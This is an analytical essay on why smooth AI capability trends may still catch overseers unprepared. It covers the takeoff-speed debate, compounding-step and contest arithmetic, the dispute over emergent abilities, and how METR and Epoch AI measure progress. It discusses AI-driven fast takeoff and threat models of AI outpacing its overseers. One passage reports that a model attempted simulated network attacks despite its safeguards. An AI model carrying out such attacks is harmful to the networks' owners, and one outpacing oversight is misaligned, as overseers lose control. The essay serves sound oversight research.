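# Why continuous capability trends may still produce strategic surprise for AI overseers

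## Strategic surprise, continuous progress and the case for reassurance

A strategic surprise is an event that catches decision makers unprepared in a way that affects the outcome, whether or not information about it existed beforehand. The term comes from the study of war, where the standard cases are the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in the same year (Operation Barbarossa) and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 (the Yom Kippur War). Writers on foreign policy have since applied it to events other than attacks. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*, an article in a Yale journal, counts the collapse of the Soviet Union as a strategic surprise because of its consequences. The working definition from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is an event that undermines the assumptions behind existing policy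 and requires a response. A rapid advance in artificial intelligence could meet that definition even if no enemy planned it.

Most measures of AI capability have risen along fairly smooth curves, and some people find this reassuring because they expect overseers to see a dangerous step coming if progress is gradual. The older literature on surprise gives reasons for caution, because lack of information is a poor explanation for the classic cases. The economist Thomas Schelling, in a foreword that SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints in part, called American unreadiness at Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary blunder" by a remarkably well-informed government. Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, went further and argued that intelligence services mostly do warn of surprise attacks, which succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings.

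It therefore helps to ask separately whether information about the event existed, whether the people who received it believed it, and whether anyone acted on it. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. According to Betts, Stalin had abundant warning of German plans but held back defensive measures because he believed this would avert the attack. A smooth capability curve affects whether information exists, but has very little bearing on whether overseers believe it or act on it.

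Roberta Wohlstetter, whose book on Pearl Harbor carried Schelling's foreword, attributed the failure there to the difficulty of picking out signals amid noise, the theory for which she is remembered in RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019). A signal is information that points to the coming event, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading information around it. An indicator is an observable development that analysts choose in advance as a sign of an approaching threat, such as the movement of fuel and ammunition towards a border. In AI, the overseers who need warning are developers' safety and security staff, outside evaluators, and governments. They rely heavily on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers' safety policies also set capability thresholds, which are in effect indicators that commit the developer to stronger safeguards once a model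 reaches a given level of ability.

### What "continuous" leaves out

Progress on a measure is continuous, whether fast or slow, if it contains no jumps that are large compared with its past rate of change.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, gives a worked example of how to measure a jump in progress. A measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is worth 95 years. If the measure had instead been rising by 40 units a year all along, the same increase would be exactly on schedule and the size of the jump would be zero, although the world would have changed just as much and just as quickly.

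The history of the world economy raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that gross world product over the past 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve, and yet the industrial revolution arrived suddenly on a scale of millennia. The essay calls such trends "continuous, but fast". Describing a trend as continuous therefore does not imply that it is slow.

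### The argument that a slightly worse system comes first

The best-known case for expecting gradual progress is *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. "Takeoff" is the field's word for the passage from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. The essay's central argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one would itself transform the world, with economic growth and military capabilities almost as great as the better one would produce. If both claims hold, a world-changing system will not arrive without a world-changing predecessor. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay passage by passage.

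Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A four-year doubling would be about as clear a signal as economic data can provide.

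Human evolution is the obvious counterexample to continuous progress. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans have built nuclear reactors. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, and that qualities nobody is optimising can change abruptly once something starts to favour them. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department and then opens one. AI developers, by contrast, optimise directly for usefulness, so they are unlikely to leave an easy tenfold improvement unused for long.

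If Christiano is right, overseers could test systems slightly below human level, see how they behave, and bring governments in before the situation became desperate. The AI safety textbook of CeSIA, a French research centre, likewise says that continuous takeoff would give more warning and make regulation comparatively easier, though not necessarily easy. But Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

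### How rare are jumps?

Christiano's argument depends on a general claim about technology that AI Impacts tried to check. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reported that single advances worth more than about ten years of past progress seem to be rare, at least on measures people naturally care about. The group had verified around five examples by then. It excluded cases where a measure first rises above zero, since every new invention produces one. It also examined the arguments for treating AI as an exception and found none convincing, but it considered the question open.

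The larger investigation, which the group substantially updated in 2020, covered 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. For each new data point, the researchers decided what the trend had been up to then, usually a straight line or an exponential. They calculated how many years of progress at the old rate the new point represented, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. They called a remainder of ten years or more a "substantial" discontinuity and a remainder of a hundred or more a "large" one. Because many historical records are sparse and noisy, a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and labeled those that did "robust".

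Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one substantial jump, and 15 contained a large one. These counts are high largely because the group went looking for abrupt change, took suggestions and offered a bounty for them, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average. Only ten events in the history the group examined produced a jump that was both large and robust, and the average trend had such a jump about once in a thousand years. Grace (2020) summed up the group's findings in *Discontinuous progress in history* by saying that jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". Neither of the two AI trends in the set, chess ratings and image recognition, contained a jump of ten years, though Grace noted that two trends is not many.

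This does support Christiano. A very large jump is unlikely on any given measure in any given year. But some features of the method make this result less reassuring for an overseer than it sounds.

The study's ten-year threshold excludes smaller jumps that could still matter to overseers. Grace remarked that chess progress was so smooth that a point four years ahead of trend, in 2008, stood out. The study's standard classes that point as continuous. Yet four years of progress arriving at once in a dangerous skill would leave an overseer who needs a year to build a safeguard unprepared.

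The past rate used as a baseline can also change. When a trend speeds up and stays fast, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* generally treats the faster rate as the new normal from the third point onwards. This is a sensible way to count jumps, but a lasting acceleration soon stops registering. Grace found that sharp changes in the rate of progress were common, with at least one in 15 of the 38 trends. The size of a jump also depends heavily on the curve chosen. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially, but 11 to 13 years ahead if one fits the steeper curve that warships had been following.

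Whether progress looks continuous also depends on the measure. In energy released per weight of explosive, nuclear weapons were a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though the evidence was weak. An official who tracked explosives by cost-effectiveness might have noticed nothing unusual in 1945.

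### Continuous physics, discontinuous events

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and for two decades the most prominent advocate of the view that AI could take off very suddenly, accepted that precursors exist but denied that they help. In his exchange with Christiano, he argued that some earlier system will always turn up in hindsight because some part of every process is continuous. For example, the first critical nuclear pile, in Chicago, was preceded by a nearly critical one an hour earlier. A precursor with 95% of the technology need not have 95% of the impact, or even 10% of it. Yudkowsky held that physics is continuous but need not yield things that "look smooth to a human brain".

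Yudkowsky's example was September 11, 2001. Nobody had to kill 100 people by flying a small plane into a building before anybody could kill 3,000 by flying large ones into buildings. No newspaper carried a story one tenth the size a year earlier. He added that he would not be surprised to learn of some smaller forerunner, and that the world's responses to the two events would still have differed far more than the events themselves. This last point matters most for overseers, because a forerunner can happen in public and still fail to work as a warning. He made a similar complaint about Covid, which came in locally predictable waves while rich countries declined to build more vaccine factories.

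Astral Codex Ten illustrates the argument with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while researchers can measure it only vaguely. The year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. The growth rate is the same throughout, and anyone who later finds the right measure can see a perfectly regular trend.

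AI Impacts collected a historical case of roughly this kind. Aircraft improved step by step from 1903, but they could not compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest regular liner, a jump equal to several centuries of progress at the earlier rate. Grace concluded more hopefully from a similar case, the intercontinental missile, that anyone who had plotted the speed of rockets against that of planes could have forecast the leap. So an abrupt event may be foreseeable from smooth data, provided that somebody has picked the right data and knows which threshold the trend is about to cross.

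Yudkowsky's reply shows that smooth inputs need not have smooth effects, but it falls short of what he wanted because it doesn't show that AI will jump. Both men also chose histories that favoured their own side, Yudkowsky the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers, and Christiano computers and economic growth. Astral Codex Ten calls this habit "reference class tennis". *Continuity Assumptions* compared the 2018 essay with the 2021 debate and observed that years of discussion had moved neither man far. Overseers can leave much of the dispute unsettled, because the gradual view is alarming enough once someone puts dates on it.

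### Gradual and fast at once

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did this in a model he published in January 2023. He is broadly on Christiano's side of the debate. The model measures AI systems by the "effective compute" used to train them, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. It estimates how long AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's review of the model explains the result.

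Davidson guesses that the more capable system needs between ten times and a billion times as much effective compute as the less capable one, with the most likely values around ten thousand times. Effective compute at first grows about tenfold a year, and at that pace a ten-thousandfold gap would take four years to close. But each generation of AI does a larger share of the research that produces the next one. Training a system also takes so much more computing power than running it that whoever can train a human-level AI can run an enormous number of copies. In Davidson's rough illustration, 100 million copies work on software and double its efficiency in about a month, which had taken human researchers about two years. Steps that more thinking can't speed up, such as building chip factories and completing months-long training runs, still slow progress.

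In the median result, going from 20% to 100% takes about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. This could happen without any sudden jump in capability. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where height changes little from one millimetre to the next but the slope is too steep to ski down safely.

The inputs are educated guesses, and Davidson's more conservative settings remove the explosive phase altogether. Some of the guesses have aged quickly. For example, the model assumes that investors recognise AI's importance around 2034, which the review already considered far too late. The exact number of years therefore deserves little trust, but the exercise still shows that a gradual model can produce a transition shorter than many governments' terms of office. AI Impacts was sceptical about jumps, but it similarly conceded that a feedback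 loop in which AI improves AI, though not strictly a discontinuity, would be much like one from a human point of view if growth sped up enough.

Even when capabilities improve smoothly, overseers will avoid surprise only if several other conditions hold. Someone must measure the ability that matters, and someone must decide in advance which results will count as indicators of danger. Those who first see the signals must pass them to people who can put them together, and these people must interpret them correctly, even against their own expectations. Their conclusion must reach senior decision makers without being weakened, and the decision makers must act while action can still help.

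## How a smooth curve produces a sudden event

A quantity that rises steadily can have an abrupt effect for ordinary reasons. A task may consist of many steps that must all go right, success may depend on which side is ahead in a contest, or outsiders may learn of progress only at intervals. An AI model may also stay the same while its price, its tools or the number of people who can use it changes overnight. Simple arithmetic can show how each of these works, and none of them requires a jump in the underlying ability.

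### Many steps that must all succeed

Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and any single failure ends it. A model completes each step with the same probability, p, regardless of what happened before. Its chance of completing the whole attack is p^50.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Approximate number of steps the model completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
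| 95% | 7.7% | 14 |
| 98% | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |

The success rate per step rises by nine percentage points from the top row to the bottom, while the chance of a completed attack rises more than a hundredfold. Someone who counted only completed attacks would see almost no attempts succeed when the per-step rate is 90%, and three in five succeed when it is 99%.

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a model's success rate per step is p, it reaches a success rate of s on tasks of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. As p approaches 1, ln(p) approaches zero and the task length rises steeply. To complete tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps half the time, a model needs success rates per step of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each doubling of task length requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last, so an overseer who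 looked only at short questions might conclude that progress was slowing to a stop.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. The evaluation group METR had found that the length of task the best agents completed half the time, measured by how long a human needs for it, was doubling every seven months. If an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent would then succeed only 0.4% of the time at a task eight times as long as the one it completes half the time. At METR's pace, its successors would succeed at that longer task 6% of the time after seven months, 25% after 14, 50% after 21 and 71% after 28. An evaluator who ran ten trials at the start would almost certainly see no successes,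 but would see about five in ten trials 21 months later.

A real 32-step test shows a similar pattern. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, includes a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two completion records were six and seven out of ten. The average step reached was about two thirds higher, but completed attacks were six or seven times as common. If every step were equally hard, completing one attempt in ten would imply a 93% success rate per step, and completing seven in ten would imply 99%.

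### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic was central to a debate about whether AI abilities can appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. In one of the paper's dozens of examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums while the computing power used to train them grew by several orders of magnitude. The score then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

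People can misjudge why a model fails at a task. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training method might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had the same broad design and about three times as many parameters, later scored above chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, answered that researchers had mostly created the jumps by their choice of scoring rule. Language models write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in a sum, digits. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If only perfect answers count, the average score is p^5. Counting the wrong tokens in the same answers gives an average of 5 × (1 − p). As p goes from 50%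 to 70% to 90%, the first score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of errors falls in a straight line from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo regraded GPT-3's sums in the lenient way, the jump disappeared. They also wrote more test questions and found that small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

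This does not remove overseers' reason to worry about unpredictable abilities, although Stanford HAI's article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* suggested that it might. The strict score is often the one that matters. A program with one wrong character may not run. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487. Only one token is wrong, but the answer is out by 7,000. Wei and colleagues had already conceded that strict scoring can disguise gradual gains as a jump, but added that knowing this does not enable anyone to predict when the jump will come.

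Later research also found jumps that remain under a more gradual scoring rule. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer. Performance still rose sharply only after the models' training loss (their error in predicting text) fell below a certain level.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of training, and tested whether the models could add longer numbers than they had practised on. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not, and the share that had learned it rose gradually with size. The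 two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error. A similar split appeared when they partly reset a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and retrained it 80 times. A version three times as large reliably relearned the skill from the same mix of data.

The experiments used small models, and nobody knows how often the largest ones split in this way. Training a large model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so a developer sees one outcome and not the smooth probability behind it. Averaging may also explain why large surveys find so few abrupt changes. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang examined thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them, but an average over thousands of models would look gradual even if many individual models had jumped.

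Compounding errors still explain some sudden jumps. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on a new benchmark. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 operations scored near zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. In one part of the benchmark the last step was a simple division, so the paper suggests that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

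### A small lead in a contest

Whether an attack works also depends on the defence. A common way to describe this is a logistic function, which has the shape of an S:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (attack − defence)))

The number k expresses how much a small advantage matters. If k is 10, and attackers start 0.2 behind defenders on some scale of skill but gain 0.1 on them each month, the attackers' success rate rises over four months from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and finally 88%. Three months before it reached 12%, it was below 1%. If k were 2, the success rate would rise only from 40% to 60% over the same four months.

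On the scale UK AISI and CAISI use to compare models' cyber skills, every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model's odds are one to a thousand, a gain of 800 points raises its chance of success to about 9%, and the next 800 points raise it to 91%. The two gains are equal on the scale, but overseers could easily miss the first.

Predicting the date of such a change requires knowing the defenders' rate of progress as well as the attackers'. In the example, the attackers might be improving by 0.15 a month and the defenders by 0.05. If the defenders doubled their pace, the rise from 12% to 88% would take eight months instead of four, and if they tripled it, the rise would never happen. If they stopped improving, it would take less than three months. A lapse in defence can therefore cause a sudden change even while AI progress stays on trend.

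### Long gaps between observations

Suppose the success rate per step in the earlier 50-step attack starts at 90% and rises by one point a month. Staff who test the developer's newest internal model every month would see the chance of a complete attack go from 0.5% to 0.9%, 1.5%, 2.7%, 4.5%, 7.7%, 13%, 22% and 36%. An outside evaluator might have access only to a model released at the start and another released eight months later, and would see the chance go from 0.5% directly to 36%.

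Schaeffer and colleagues list gaps between model sizes as one cause of apparent emergence. OpenAI offered the public only four sizes of GPT-3, and the two largest had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Any gradual change over that 26-fold range would look like a single step.

Outsiders also need time to test a model once they have it. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights, the model's parameters, by July 27. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment on July 23. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber skill rested on a single benchmark with 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models.

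Closer contact with developers would remove much of this kind of surprise, because somebody could test the intermediate models, but it would do little about changes that happen after a model is finished.

### New access to an unchanged model

A model that completes an attack one time in ten is of limited use to a criminal who can afford only one attempt. If the price falls to a twentieth, the same money buys 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%.

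Repeated attempts at a task are only partly independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) cites METR figures from running the same model on the same task several times. The runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Repetition therefore helps an attacker less than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest, though when attempts take few resources, the attacker can also try many different targets.

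Publishing a model's weights has a similar effect. The model's scores don't change, but its developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Moonshot's K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such operations. Once the weights are public, Moonshot can no longer limit who gives K3 that instruction.

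A new way of using a model can matter as much as a change in price. Wei and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers and requires no retraining. On mathematical word problems it beat ordinary prompting only in models of about 100 billion parameters or more, so someone who had tried it on smaller models would have had reason to dismiss it. CeSIA's textbook describes a related possibility, a "hardware overhang", in which the world already has enough computers to run many powerful AI systems and lacks only the software. Many such systems could then appear soon after the first one.

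The best-known surprise in recent AI also involved access. GPT-3 dated from 2020, but *Emergence* (2025) reports that the public release of ChatGPT surprised both researchers and the public with abilities that some had thought were a decade away. According to the forum essay *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, even attentive forecasters predicted a narrow measure well but did not ask what the world would look like once the prediction came true. The essay's author admits missing both the change in public opinion after ChatGPT and the readiness of companies to connect such systems to the internet, and thinks both were foreseeable.

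### What it takes to predict the jump

An obvious objection to the arithmetic of many steps is that anyone who tracks p and knows the number of steps can calculate the jump in advance, and so should not be surprised by it. For example, if a model's error rate per step has just halved from 10% to 5% and seems likely to keep halving, its chance of completing 50 steps will probably rise from 7.7% to 28% and then 53% over the next two halvings.

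The objection is correct, and it means overseers should measure partial progress. In the simulated network attack, the average step reached is informative long before completed attacks become common. Some broad regularities also help. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95, across 31 models and 12 benchmarks, between scores and the number of bits a model needs to encode each character of text. But overseers need more than this to forecast a particular dangerous ability, and they often don't have it.

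Predicting success on a long task requires a very precise estimate of p, the success rate per step. If the true rate is 98%, the usual margin of error after 3,000 single-step trials is still about half a percentage point either way, which puts the chance of completing 50 steps anywhere between 28% and 47%. Measuring success on the whole task is no better when there are few attempts. K3's result of one success in ten is compatible with a true rate below 1% or above 40%.

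They also need to know whether p stays constant during a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately easy exercise in which a model looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. At a constant 99% per step, a model would complete 69 steps without error about half the time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 steps. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier answers, the models made more mistakes of their own. This happened to larger models too, but not to models trained to reason before answering. In 2025, one version of GPT-5 with this training managed more than 2,100 steps in one go. Anyone who had estimated p from the first step would have been much too optimistic about the models without this training. For an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes, the same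 calculation would be too pessimistic.

Researchers disagree about how the risk of failure changes during a task. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant rate and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk falls as a task proceeds. Ruiqi Zhao replied that the usual curves of success against task length cannot show this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve whether the risk within each task falls, stays constant or rises. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases. In METR's data, such runs gave no evidence of a falling risk and, for five leading models, some evidence against it, though only under assumptions that the data cannot verify.

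METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks AI models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time, and that there were too few tasks to measure a 95% level with confidence. According to Zhao, a statistical model by Jonas Moss that allows for differences in difficulty changes the 80% figure by about a factor of ten. At the seven-month doubling time Ord used, that shifts a forecast of 80% reliability by nearly two years.

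Forecasters also have to choose the right measure before the event. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with lower training loss on only 18 of them. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, went up and down, got worse, or improved suddenly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stay the same, but a government comparing models from rival companies can't assume that they do. A measure that changes smoothly may also be a poor guide to the real outcome. In a word-unscrambling test, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that token errors were only weakly related to fully correct answers, and concluded that converting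 forecasts from such measures back into accuracy would be too noisy to be useful.

In a contest, overseers also need to know the state of the defence, and the companies and agencies under attack hold much of that information. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for triggering alarms and a route that its designers had built in. Its results describe only the attackers' side of the equation and provide no information about k.

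All of this assumes that somebody has written down the steps. The designers of a 32-step test have such a list, but nobody has one for an AI system taking over most of the research that produces its successor, or for a form of attack that no one has tried. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, returns to the nuclear chain reaction that Yudkowsky had used against Christiano. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one more, and grows if it leads to slightly more than one. At 1.01, a thousand generations multiply the neutrons about 21,000 times. A physicist who can measure that number knows that the threshold is exactly 1. The page argues that AI may have thresholds of this kind and that nobody knows where they are. Its main evidence is the comparison with chimpanzees,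 which Christiano had already answered and which only weakly supports any particular threshold in AI. But if such a threshold exists, an overseer who doesn't know where it is can't tell how close a model is to it.

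## What the AI trend lines measure, and the case of Claude Mythos

The claim that AI progress is smooth rests largely on two graphs. One plots METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time. The other plots the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI fits statistically from many benchmarks. Both reduce a model's results on many tests to one number, and the shape of each line depends partly on how METR and Epoch AI do this.

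### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The group pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

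P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human needs to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and α sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and each doubling of task length lowers the number inside σ by 0.6. The model then succeeds at 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is only about 24 minutes.

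METR compares models with a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and its tasks are tidier than most real work. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do whatever a person does in two hours. Its 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is also an average, and its chances on individual tasks vary widely. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

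In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the growth rate. The estimate depends heavily on the starting year.

| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in a year at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The results also depend on the choice of tasks. On the old collection, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. Changing the tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, mostly because the new tasks differed in difficulty. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons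 less.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length, or time horizon, was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR had by then added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The exponential trend therefore describes work whose results a program can check, and is a much poorer guide to work that needs judgment. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) adds that the capabilities are becoming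 harder to measure.

### How Epoch combines many tests

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years before models score close to the maximum, a state known as saturation. Epoch's index gets round this by linking benchmarks of different difficulty. Its basic equation is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The score of model m on benchmark b depends on the gap between the model's capability, C_m, and the benchmark's difficulty, D_b. The number α_b measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If α_b is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Epoch estimates C, D and α from the scores alone, by finding the values that best reproduce all the scores together. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same test.

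The size of a unit is arbitrary because Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the American company Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch's data up to September 1, 2026, the highest score was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch's trend line reaches about 169 in early December.

### The bend in 2024

That line has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason before answering. The best models without this training had been gaining six points a year. The newer line also starts almost five points above the older one, which equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. That gap is far too small to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. Yet Fable 5 got its score in June 2026, and a forecast made in September 2024 by extending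 the older line would not have reached that score until 2029.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the bend was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of progress, then comparing each curve's predictions with later results. On three measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests), a pair of straight lines predicted the later results best, with a steeper line for reasoning models than for the others.

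The fourth measure, the coding test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers' recent training has not targeted these conditions. There was also only about a year of earlier data, which makes a change in the trend harder to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes intensive training easier.

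The date of the bend is less certain than its existence. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it at April 2024 on the ECI, before the first reasoning model, and at October 2024 on METR's measure.

### Whether the steps on the scale are equal

Lewis (2026), in the August essay *General capability*, argued that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so words such as "smooth", "jump" and "accelerating" partly describe the chosen scale.

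Lewis accepts that AI tests put models in roughly the right order, but denies that they measure how far apart the models are. Mathematics tests have the same limitation. Someone who gets six out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better. A degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer.

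The ECI rises in nearly straight lines while time horizons shoot upwards, but Lewis considers the two graphs essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. On METR's tests, each additional six percentage points of tasks completed corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so steady growth in the percentage looks explosive when plotted as a horizon. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, released less than three months later, at 719. If the horizon itself is treated as capability, that one upgrade was a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

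The function σ sets the size of the steps in the ECI. A rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two, because Epoch follows the convention of using a logistic curve. Epoch's own tests found that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits the scores about equally well. Lewis thinks this choice has little effect on the broad picture and worries more about the benchmarks, since people write them to separate the models of the day. Reasoning models arrived alongside a wave of new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. On average, the new tests separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Giving reasoning tests to reasoning models could bend the line even if progress had been constant.

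METR's measure may contain the same distortion. The shortest quarter of its tasks come from one collection and most of the rest from another, and the trend steepens at about the point where the first collection runs out. If METR's measure is distorted in this way, the two measures do not independently confirm the acceleration. Lewis also notes that if Opus 4.6 had passed all the short tasks it failed, its 50% horizon would have been about 25% lower, because METR's fitted curve would have been steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

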